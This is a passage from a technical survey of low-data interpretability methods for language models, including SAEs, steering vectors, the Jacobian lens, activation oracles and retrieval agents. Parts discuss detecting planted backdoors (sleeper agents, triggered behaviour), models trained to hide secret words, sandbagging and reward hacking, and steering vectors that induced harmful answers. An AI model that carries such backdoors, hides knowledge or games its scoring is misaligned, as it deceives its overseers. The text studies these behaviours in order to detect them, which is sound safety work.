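where coherence is the length of the members' average after each has been rescaled to length 1. It is close to 1 when they all point the same way. Rumbelow tested the score on dictionaries of about 5,000 regions, built from the same text in five random orders. The average cosine between matched regions was 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest D and 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest. The rank correlation between D and this cosine was about 0.68. The score follows the same logic as the earlier noise formula.

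Rumbelow used small datasets to look for the secret word in each of 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, which had been trained to give hints about it without ever writing it. For each version, Rumbelow built a dictionary from 500 transcripts and listed the regions that the original model never entered. In 17 versions, at least one listed region had the secret word among its four closest vocabulary entries. Picking out the right region is harder for someone who doesn't know the word. Looking only at the two regions that the retrained model used most heavily compared with the original worked for 13 versions.

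### Letting the model write the text

Cho and colleagues' FaithfulSAE is an ordinary SAE trained only on text that the model generates itself, with no prompt except the marker that opens a document. They were concerned that web pages or chat data may contain material the model never learned to handle, and that an SAE trained on it will learn latents that reflect the dataset more than the model. They used 100 million tokens, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B, and one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough to train the SAE.

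Self-written text gave more reproducible latents than instruction data. The models in that test had not been trained to follow instructions. For Pythia-2.8B, runs with two different seeds shared 29% of their latents with self-written text and 13% to 22% with three instruction datasets. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the advantage over two of the three datasets was negligible.

Self-written text mostly lost its advantage when compared with web text. It gave lower seed overlap than the Pile, a public collection of mostly web and academic text, for all five models that Cho and colleagues compared. It also gave lower overlap than FineWeb, the web collection that Ghosh and colleagues used, for four of the five. One likely reason is that the generated text lacks variety. The first tokens of Gemma 2B's documents covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

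The FaithfulSAEs had the best probing score in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. So the SAEs with more reproducible latents were usually not the better ones for probing, much as in Ghosh and colleagues' results. The method doesn't reduce the number of tokens needed, and a model takes longer to write text than to read it. The method is mainly useful for models whose training data is secret or scarce, and Cho and colleagues suggest biology and robotics as examples.

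### Claims that a small budget can support

An SAE trained on 25 to 50 million well-mixed activations reconstructs almost as well as one trained on 500 million, and its best latent for a labelled concept is usually about as accurate. That is enough data to choose a latent with labels and test it on new texts, although SAE probes did no better on average than plain probes. Such an SAE is weak evidence for a claim about one particular latent, for example that the model has a separate feature for sarcasm, because another training run may not produce that latent.

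A convincing description doesn't show that a latent is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents collapsed.

A better check is to train a second SAE from a different seed and rely only on latents that appear in both. Two runs on 50 million activations each use a fifth as many in total as one run on 500 million, and they provide evidence of reproducibility that a single run can't. A latent that fails the check may still belong to a reproducible subspace, so the failure is evidence against that direction, not the whole subspace.

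Gerasimov and colleagues took this idea further by building a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often across several runs. After training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. But each of the original SAEs had trained on a billion tokens, so it is not yet known whether pooling works as well for runs of 50 million.

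## Directions from one example, from no labels or from the weights alone

An SAE needs no labels, but it trains on millions of tokens. Other methods need only one pair of texts, a few unlabelled prompts, or the model's weights. With so little data, most of these methods get their information about the concept from the link between the model's activations and the words it writes.

### One pair or one prompt

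In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built steering vectors from a single contrast pair. They ran two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model, subtracted one activation from the other at a chosen layer, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt.

The earlier noise formula gives an expected cosine between the direction from a single pair and the true direction of 0.20 when r = 25 and 0.71 when r = 1. Someone with one pair can't tell which case applies, because estimating r takes at least two pairs.

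In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used a single pair of answers to probe models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They took the difference between a model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then scored new prompts along that direction, with an AUROC above 0.99. The method required no examples of the trigger or the behaviour, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that such a probe does require a hypothesis about the behaviour.

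By the earlier Gaussian formula, even a direction with a cosine of 0.20 to the true direction reaches an AUROC of 0.99 if the classes lie about 17 standard deviations apart along the true direction. Training a model to behave completely differently whenever a trigger appears could well produce a gap that large. Misbehaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model may produce a much smaller gap, and then one pair might not help much.

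In *Investigating Generalization of One-shot LLM Steering Vectors*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained a vector on one prompt and a desired reply. They added the vector to the model's activations and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave the reply a high probability. By construction, the vector has a causal effect on the model's reply to that prompt. But one reply can't determine the vector's thousands of components, so very different vectors may work equally well, which makes the direction's stability doubtful. One example also can't distinguish the intended concept from broader ones that would produce the same reply. Vectors trained to make a model write insecure code also made it answer unrelated questions harmfully.

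In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) found steering vectors without specifying a desired reply. Their method adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different starting points give different vectors, and someone has to steer with each one to find out what it does. Steering with one vector, found using a single arithmetic prompt, raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. But the search can't be aimed at a chosen concept such as formality, and picking the best vector by its accuracy requires problems with known answers.

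In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) started with a German-language steering vector built from many pairs and found a piece of text that reproduced its effect almost perfectly. This method doesn't save any data, because it requires the original vector.

### Many texts but no labels

Contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction in unlabelled statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, present each statement twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtract each group's average activation, so that a probe can't simply read the added word. They then train a probe p to minimise

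[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

Truth isn't the only property that satisfies the two conditions. A probe that accepts "Yes" for every statement about France and "No" for every other statement also has zero loss, although it doesn't detect truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the statements yields such a probe, provided the probe is flexible enough. A linear probe can find only properties that the model represents in a suitable form, but there are still many of these.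 When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words at random to film reviews, the search tended to find which word had been added instead of the reviewer's opinion.

More unlabelled statements don't solve this, because the wrong property satisfies the conditions on all of them. The loss also stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so even a successful search needs at least one label to identify which end of the direction means "true".

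Another option is to use the model's own predictions as labels. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) do this for gender in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*. They weight each prompt by the difference between the probabilities the model gives to female and male words as its continuation. A prompt with probabilities of 0.8 for "she" and 0.1 for "he" would have a weight of 0.7, and one with 0.45 and 0.40 a weight of only 0.05. The direction is the difference between the weighted average activations of the prompts that lean female and those that lean male. Clear cases therefore count most without anyone having to label them, but the method needs a concept that specific words reveal, and any mistake in the model's predictions becomes a mistake in the labels.

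### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the same link to output words but needs no texts about the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it to derive one direction for every token in the vocabulary from a set of ordinary prompts.

At the last layer, a model scores token w with the dot product u_w · h_final, where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, the table that converts activations into scores for words. (A rescaling step comes first, which the derivation leaves out.) The direction for w at an earlier layer follows in four steps:

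1. Add a small change δ to the activation h at that layer. The final activation then changes by approximately Kδ, where K = ∂h_final/∂h is the Jacobian, a d × d table of how much each final number responds to each earlier one.
2. The score of w therefore changes by u_w · Kδ, which equals (Kᵀu_w) · δ.
3. K varies with the text, so average it over many prompts, over the positions of the changed token, and over all the positions from there onwards where the effect can appear. Call the average J.
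4. The direction for w is Jᵀu_w.

Suppose a model with d = 2 has the unembedding row (1, 0) for "French", and its later layers add half of the second coordinate to the first. An activation of (0, 2) then becomes (1, 2) at the end, which gives "French" a score of 1. The older logit lens applies the unembedding row directly to the earlier activation and gives a score of 0. The J-lens uses the direction (1, 0.5) and gives the correct score of 1.

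Averaging also determines which directions the lens can find. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that for a direction v of length 1,

‖Jv‖ = (average size of the effect) × (agreement across positions) × (agreement across contexts)

where each agreement lies between 0 and 1. If moving along v changes the final activation by (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the average change has a length of only 0.71. If the changes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel, and the lens misses a direction that matters in both contexts. Extra prompts don't help, because this is a consequence of the averaging and not an estimation error.

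### How many prompts the lens needs

Gurnee and colleagues normally use 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each to get a direction for every vocabulary token at every layer. This total of 128,000 tokens is less than 3% of the smallest sample on which Ghosh and colleagues trained an SAE.

They tested lenses built from fewer prompts on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test prompts make the model work out an unstated word, such as "Mars" in a question whose answer is "red", and the score depends on how high the lens ranks that word. A J-lens built from as few as ten prompts beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which fits a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. Using up to 1,000 prompts brought modest gains.

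Ten prompts are thus enough for a useful readout, but the directions may still be unstable. A word can keep its rank while its direction changes, and the test counts a success if the word ranks highly at any layer. Studies of other kinds of model offer encouraging but indirect evidence. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the similarities between the layers of a vision-language model looked much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. *JLD* (2026) fits a similar lens to an image encoder. The subspace from ten images overlapped the one from 100 images by 0.88, where 1 means identical, and the subspaces from two separate halves of 50 images each overlapped the full fit by 0.94 to 0.96. The halves are part of the full set, however, so these figures are inflated in the same way as Braun's cosines. A direct test would fit two lenses to separate sets of prompts and compare their directions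 for the same word.

A stopping rule can't replace that test. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) stopped fitting one of their lenses when the average relative change in J fell below 0.2%. If they measured the change after each new text, and a single text's Jacobian typically differs from the average by as much as the size of the average, the nth text changes J by about 1/n. The rule then stops after about 500 texts, when the error in J is still about 1/√500, or 4.5%, more than 20 times the 0.2% threshold.

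The lens reduces the amount of text needed, but not necessarily the computing time. Each prompt requires one backward pass, a computation that traces effects back through the network, for each of the d output dimensions. For d = 4,096, that is about 41,000 passes for ten prompts and 4.1 million for 1,000, although computers can run many at once. Dimofte and colleagues estimate that reproducing their experiments would take 90 hours on one graphics card, with most of that time spent fitting lenses.

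### Causal effect and prediction

The J-lens does best on tests of causal effect. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the J-lens direction for the model's choice with the direction for an alternative, the alternative appeared among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

They then tried ordinary concept vectors, each made from a single prompt. For each concept, they recorded the activation before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder, and rescaled both parts to the same length. Swapping the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, even though the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance.

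If the two parts are at right angles, the full vector has a cosine of only about 0.26 with the part that produces most of the effect in the swap test. A direction made from average activations can therefore differ greatly from a J-lens direction even when neither has any sampling error. The swap test covers only what the model reports, though, and the rest of the vector may well affect other behaviour.

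The J-lens is weaker at prediction. Dimofte and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which steer an agent through a grid. They cut off the model's written reasoning at a token, forced the model to choose a move, and trained probes to predict that move from the token's activation. They also measured how "loud" the topic of direction was at each token, defined as the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gave to several hundred direction words.

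Probes were more accurate on louder tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on other random tokens and 0.75 on the loudest ones. For Qwen, the figures were 0.35 and 0.43. Guessing among the four moves gives 0.25. The pattern held after Dimofte and colleagues removed direction words and their neighbours, and the loudness of words about the grid's layout didn't predict probe accuracy. But when they used the lens itself to choose the move, its accuracy was only 0.27 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.33 for Qwen. The lens was useful for locating activations that contained information about the move, but poor for reading the move from them.

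This is still useful to someone with few labels, because choosing token positions by trial and error uses up labelled examples, while measuring loudness needs a word list but no labels. For choosing a layer, loudness did no better than taking the middle one. Training only on loud tokens also made the GPT-OSS-20B probe worse on random tokens (0.61 instead of 0.66), so it is better to train on varied positions and apply the probe at loud ones. The evidence comes from one environment, and a second test, on the contents of the grid's cells, was inconclusive because the probes could barely decode them anywhere.

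The lens may also work less well on small models and in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large production models, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much smaller one. Gurnee and colleagues also found the readouts noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. A variant described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives fewer incoherent words in early layers, and its directions have larger causal effects.

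### Concepts that take more than one token

The lens has a direction for "black" but none for "blackmail", which the model's vocabulary splits into several tokens. Averaging the directions of the pieces doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then share a direction (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*). The lens also has no direction for many concepts that researchers want to monitor, such as "deliberate underperformance", because they have no token of their own.

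Gurnee and colleagues' template lens gets around this by returning to examples. For each of about 12,700 words, a language model writes passages that end just before the word would appear. The direction is

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average last activation for that word's passages, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages. This is discriminant analysis with shrinkage, the method that suffered from poorly estimated covariances in the earlier comparisons. A result from statistics, Stein's lemma, connects it to the J-lens: if activations were Gaussian, the average effect of a small change on the probability of a word would equal a covariance-adjusted average of this kind. Real activations are far from Gaussian, so the two lenses agree only roughly.

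The template lens read multi-token words about as well as single-token ones, while the J-lens got sharply worse as words grew longer. Swapping the template lens's directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this extension of the J-lens needs a few hundred passages for each word, so it loses the J-lens's main advantage of needing less data.

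Gong and colleagues need only one text per concept. They insert the concept into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. They subtract the usual activation at each position, take a weighted average over the sentence about Paris, and use the J-lens to convert the result to other layers. To test the method, they split each of 500 single-token words into two parts, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and compared the direction derived from each split word with the 500 original J-lens directions. The closest match was the correct word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time.

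In a harder test, the model had to infer an unstated phrase from indirect clues, and the method first had to propose candidate phrases. The correct phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and the lens, so most failures occurred because the method hadn't proposed it. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a researcher who already has a concept in mind, although they measure ranking and give little information about false alarms.

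Asking a yes-or-no question is another way to get a one-token answer for a long concept. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses such questions to derive directions in vision-language models, so probing a new concept only requires a new question.

### Directions from the weights

The simplest data-free direction is a row of the unembedding matrix, or the difference between two rows. Apart from the rescaling step, the dot product of the last layer's activation with the row for "French" minus the row for "German" is exactly the difference between the two words' logits. Using the logit lens means assuming that the same direction works in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that unembedding rows and J-lens directions were nearly at right angles in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. The average cosine between them rose to about 0.7 around the middle and approached 1 at the end. An unembedding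 row is therefore a reasonable first guess in late layers but a poor one in early layers.

Other weight matrices have no words attached, so researchers split them into simpler parts. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the input's component along b by σ and adds that amount of a to the output. The largest σ comes first, so a₁ is the direction in which the matrix has its strongest effect.

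The calculation involves no sampling, so repeating it on the same weights gives the same vectors unless two values of σ are equal. This stability isn't evidence that the vectors match concepts. Suppose a matrix adds a different concept for each of two unrelated inputs, equally strongly, along directions 60 degrees apart. Singular vectors must be at right angles, so a₁ lies halfway between the two concepts, 30 degrees from each. Under superposition, concept directions often overlap, although usually by less than this.

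The method is more likely to work on the difference between two versions of a model. If fine-tuning taught the model to mention whales whenever a trigger appears, one term should dominate the change in the weights, with its b pointing to the trigger and its a pointing to whales. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, *Watch the Weights* used such vectors to monitor backdoored language models and stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It found the directions without any text but needed a collection of harmless prompts to set the alarm threshold.

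Petrowitsch and colleagues translated these vectors into words for backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. With an improved J-lens, the top ten words included one naming the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. The improved lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12, but fitting it took 64 prompts and some labelled tasks, so the complete method does need data.

Their controls are a good model for other work on weights. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The vectors for what the weights respond to often ranked the trigger first or second, but they ranked it just as high in the control model, which had no backdoor. The vectors only reflected what was in the training prompts, but without the control they would have seemed to detect the backdoor.

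*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced WeightLens, which describes features from weights without running the model on a dataset. The features come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate one component of a layer. For features that depend only on the current token, WeightLens matched or outperformed descriptions based on activations, but features that depend on context are harder to describe this way. Training the transcoder still takes a large amount of text, so the method reduces the data needed to describe directions but not the data needed to find them.

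The most thorough test of fidelity for a data-free method used an image-text model. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They split the weights of individual attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, into singular vectors and expressed each vector as a sum of a few phrases. They measured how well the phrases reconstructed the vector and checked whether strengthening or weakening individual vectors changed the model's performance as expected.

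This is easier in CLIP because its text encoder can turn any phrase into a vector in the same space as its images. A language model's middle layers have no such encoder. Gentile and colleagues say that earlier work on language models looked up the tokens nearest to a vector, which misses part of the vector's meaning. Petrowitsch and colleagues' test is the closest equivalent for language models, but it covers changes from fine-tuning and checks only whether an expected word ranks highly. It doesn't show that ordinary concepts such as truth or formality can be found in a model's weights as accurately.

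### Data for checking

All of these directions still need data for testing. Testing whether they predict reliably requires labelled texts of different kinds. A causal test requires prompts on which to steer the model and random directions of the same length for comparison. Testing stability requires a second pair, a second set of prompts or, for directions read from weights, a second training run of the model, which few researchers can afford.

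Finding a J-lens direction takes no labels, so the researcher from the beginning of this report can use all 20 labelled sentences for testing. With a probe, only half of them were available for that. By a standard approximation, testing on all 20 cuts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 from about 0.11 to 0.07. An error of 0.07 is small enough to reject a useless direction but too large to choose between two good ones. The advantage disappears if the researcher uses the same 20 labels to pick the best of ten related words.

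## Shared and pretrained tools for researchers with small budgets

Researchers can also start from tools that someone else has paid to train. These include published SAEs, networks that turn a written description into a steering vector, and language models that answer questions about activations.

### Published SAEs

Researchers studying Gemma-2-9B can download an SAE from the Gemma Scope collection, which took billions of tokens to train, and search the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website, for a suitable latent. This requires no labels, but the descriptions are often poor, as the AXBENCH comparison showed.

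Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *automating interpretability with agents* that 38% of the latent descriptions from Delphi, an automatic tool, fail. Some are factually wrong, and others miss that a latent mainly affects the model's output. Human experts' descriptions scored 58%, compared with 84% for Delphi's, so a high score may not mean that a description is good. Users therefore have to test a latent on labelled texts, whatever its description.

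### Steering vectors from a description

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network, *HYPERSTEER*, to produce a steering vector for any concept a user can describe. The network starts as a copy of the model it will steer, without some of the last layers. It takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and converts its final activation into a vector, which is added to the model's residual stream. The best version also takes the model's activations on the user's prompt as input. Training adjusts only the network, to make the steered model more likely to write a reference reply that expresses the concept.

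The training set had 16,000 descriptions of Gemma Scope latents with 72 prompts each, or about 1.15 million examples. The table gives steering scores on AXBENCH's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Examples of the tested concepts in training | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model in words | No | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | No | 0.608 | 0.934 |
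| HyperSteer, description only | No | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.178 | 0.322 |

The last two rows use a different set of 500 concepts, but the two sets are probably about equally difficult, because instructing the model scored about the same on both.

The best version produces a vector that changes with the prompt, so it doesn't give a single direction for a concept. The description-only version produces a single direction without any examples of the concept, and its directions steered about twice as well as the difference in means. But the unseen concepts came from the same collection of latent descriptions as the training concepts, so the results don't show how the network would handle a very different kind of concept.

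A HyperSteer network works only for the model it was built for. According to Sun and colleagues' fitted curve, training a new network takes less computation per concept than training separate ReFT-r1 vectors only when it covers about 285 concepts or more, so it makes no sense to train one for a single concept on a new model.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the side effects of 23 methods. On Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer raised the rating for expressing the concept by 0.79 points and lowered the rating for answering the user's request by 0.34. Written instructions did better on both, raising the first rating by 0.96 and lowering the second by 0.11. On prompts in four languages other than English, HyperSteer expressed the concept just as strongly but lowered the rating for answering the request by 0.72. No method that steers activations expressed concepts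 more strongly than written instructions without also causing more side effects overall.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, it starts as a copy of the model under study. The user records one or more activations and writes a prompt with a placeholder token for each, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at each placeholder becomes

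h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation. The rescaling makes the added vector as long as h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), the result is (3, 9).

Training used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. About 600,000 of these trained the oracles to predict the words before or after an activation, and the rest trained them to answer questions about system prompts or yes-or-no questions about a text. Training took 10 hours on an H100 graphics card for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks involving models with hidden knowledge or behaviour.

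*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports less success with the published oracles. About half the answers were too generic to be useful, and others were invented. For example, when the model was working on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle mentioned the letters in "BANANA".

Correct answers are hard to interpret too, because the oracle may only be reconstructing the nearby text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* raises this objection to several earlier methods, because a model that saw only the input text did as well or better on some of their tests. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this problem by giving a model complete and incomplete versions of the same puzzles, then recording activations on identical words. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54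 cases. But it also detected a weak steering vector for pirate speech before the model's output showed any sign of it, so its answers can sometimes reflect more than the text.

The oracle's AUROC was at most 0.60 for detecting answers that a user's opinion had swayed. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute such results largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On a similar task, they found an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUROC.

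Bauer and colleagues improved the training data and other parts of the training recipe, but they describe the gains in capability as marginal, and the new oracles still often invent details. Asking the same question several times is a better safeguard. On a test with secret words, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight runs agreed on, 94.3% of those answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items had one.

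What an oracle is good at also depends on its training data, which researchers who download one don't choose. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), changing the training set raised the AUROC for detecting reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) from 0.808 to 0.950, but lowered the average over five tests from 0.849 to 0.817.

### HARP: searching stored activations

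An SAE or an oracle compresses a large set of activations into its weights. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, keep the activations themselves and let an agent search them. Their method, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), requires no training. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma-2-9B and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around its token. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't see the text behind the activation it is studying, then works in a loop:

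1. It retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads the text around them.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what these texts share, such as music.
3. It computes a direction u, usually the difference in means between retrieved activations that fit the hypothesis and others that don't.
4. It removes this direction from the activation, a′ = a − (u · a)u, and searches again. If music no longer turns up, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

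When the user names the concept, the agent instead writes 25 contrast pairs and takes the difference in means. Each text gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting ten named concepts (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Same, with only closely related texts as negatives | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering (0–2) | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
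| Finding a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also did best at listing the main concepts in congressional bills and Wikipedia passages. Balasubramanian and Feizi report a gain of 1.6 to 1.9 times in coverage of those concepts. They also write in the abstract that HARP outperforms the trained tools at eliciting secrets, but this is true only for gender. The oracle did better on secret words, even though the scoring accepted related guesses such as "music" for "song", which suits HARP because it looks for themes.

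The detection result is good evidence for contrast pairs but not for retrieval, because the direction comes from 25 pairs that the agent wrote and doesn't use the 26 million stored activations. The steering and gender results use the same kind of direction. The oracle was also at a disadvantage in detection, because it received one average activation per text while HARP scored every token. The SAE had to use the latent whose published description defined the concept, and AXBENCH had already shown that this way of choosing a latent works badly.

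Retrieval did well on listing concepts and on the secret words, where a single search came within seven points of the oracle. It worked poorly on the bills at first because the database contained too few legal texts. Adding a small set of other legal documents fixed this, whereas an SAE or an oracle would have needed retraining.

### Whether trained tools add anything to their data

Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained tools do not yet extract insights beyond their training data. They compare these tools to a "lossy database", which has lost information through compression.

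HARP searched its own sample of documents, not the data used to train the SAE or the oracle. Its results show only that simple methods can solve most of these tasks. A trained tool could still solve them in another way or succeed at tasks where retrieval fails. Balasubramanian and Feizi say that their results don't set an upper bound on trained methods, and they call for harder benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The closest test is *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which agents predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents that could consult an activation oracle, an SAE or a third tool that describes activations in words did no better than an agent that only read the transcript. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between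 them. The result adds to the doubts about trained tools but doesn't strengthen the case for retrieval, which the study didn't test.

### Moving a direction to another model

A direction found in one model doesn't fit another, whose activations may even have a different number of dimensions. Researchers can translate it with a map. They run the same prompts through both models, put the activations in the rows of two matrices X and Y, and find the matrix W that minimises

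‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

A direction v in the first model then becomes vW in the second. The prompts need no labels.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar map, without the penalty, to transfer steering vectors for 11 concepts between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The transferred vectors often worked about as well as the receiving model's own. Vectors from a model with 0.5 billion parameters could also steer one with 7 billion.

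*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this depends on the prompts, using all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models. The table shows the mapped direction's effect as a share of the effect of the second model's own direction. ARC and TruthfulQA are question sets on which the direction is used to pick the correct answer.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
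|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the direction is used on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough on average, but the worst draw recovered only 44%. Random directions recovered almost nothing.

The map fails when the prompts used to fit it don't vary along the direction. Suppose two models have identical two-dimensional activations, but the prompts differ only in the first coordinate. The map then has no data on the second coordinate and sets it to zero. A direction of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0), which is 53 degrees off. More prompts of the same kind don't help. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to derive a score for how much of a direction the prompts cover, which doesn't require labels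 from the second model. For refusal, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

Mapping saves fewer labels than these results suggest. A refusal direction built directly in the second model from the same 32 requests recovered 97%, so mapping saved no labels. Mapping the ARC direction saved about 25 labelled questions. Mapping is most useful when a labelled set is private or expensive and its owner will share the direction but not the texts.

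### The cost of one concept

The next table estimates the resources needed to find one concept in Gemma-2-9B, whose activations each contain 3,584 numbers. It assumes texts of 100 tokens, two bytes per stored number and an A100 graphics card that runs 25 million tokens an hour through the whole model. "Est." marks figures calculated from these assumptions or chosen as a reasonable budget. The other figures come from the studies already described.

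| Method | Labelled texts | Tokens run through the model | GPU hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 300 (150 pairs) | 30,000 (est.) | under 0.1 (est.) | 2 MB (est.) |
| Tuned probe | 600, with validation (est.) | 60,000 (est.) | under 0.1 (est.) | 4 MB (est.) |
| Published SAE, 16,384 latents | 144 | 14,400 (est.) | under 0.1 (est.) | 0.2 GB (est.) |
| Newly trained SAE, same size | 144 | 500 million | 11 (est.) | 360 GB (est.) |
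| Retrieval agent with database | None; the agent writes 25 pairs | 26 million | 1 (est.) | 190 GB (est.) |

The new SAE keeps one activation in ten, as Ghosh and colleagues did in their 50-million runs. Every method also needs the model's weights, which take up about 18 GB, and labelled texts for testing. An accuracy of 90% measured on 200 test texts has a standard error of about two percentage points.

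Running the retrieval agent also incurs the cost of language model calls, with up to 25 steps for each activation when it is looking for unknown concepts. When the user can name the concept, the agent doesn't need the database and costs about as much as a difference in means.

For a single concept, labelling probably costs more than computing. Renting a graphics card for the new SAE costs $22, assuming a rate of $2 an hour. Labelling 600 texts at one minute each takes a person ten hours. A language model can write the texts cheaply, as AXBENCH showed, but a person still has to check them. The new SAE is better value for a researcher who has many concepts to study.

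### Barriers that remain

On these figures, lightweight methods let people without a large budget do some of the research in this field. Armstrong and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each, including those on compressed versions of models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A student with one such card can find a direction in a 9-billion-parameter model in minutes and repeat the process on fresh samples.

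But this requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through an API. Outsiders can't map a direction from an open model either, because the map needs activations from both models. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, but their co-authors at Anthropic ran those experiments.

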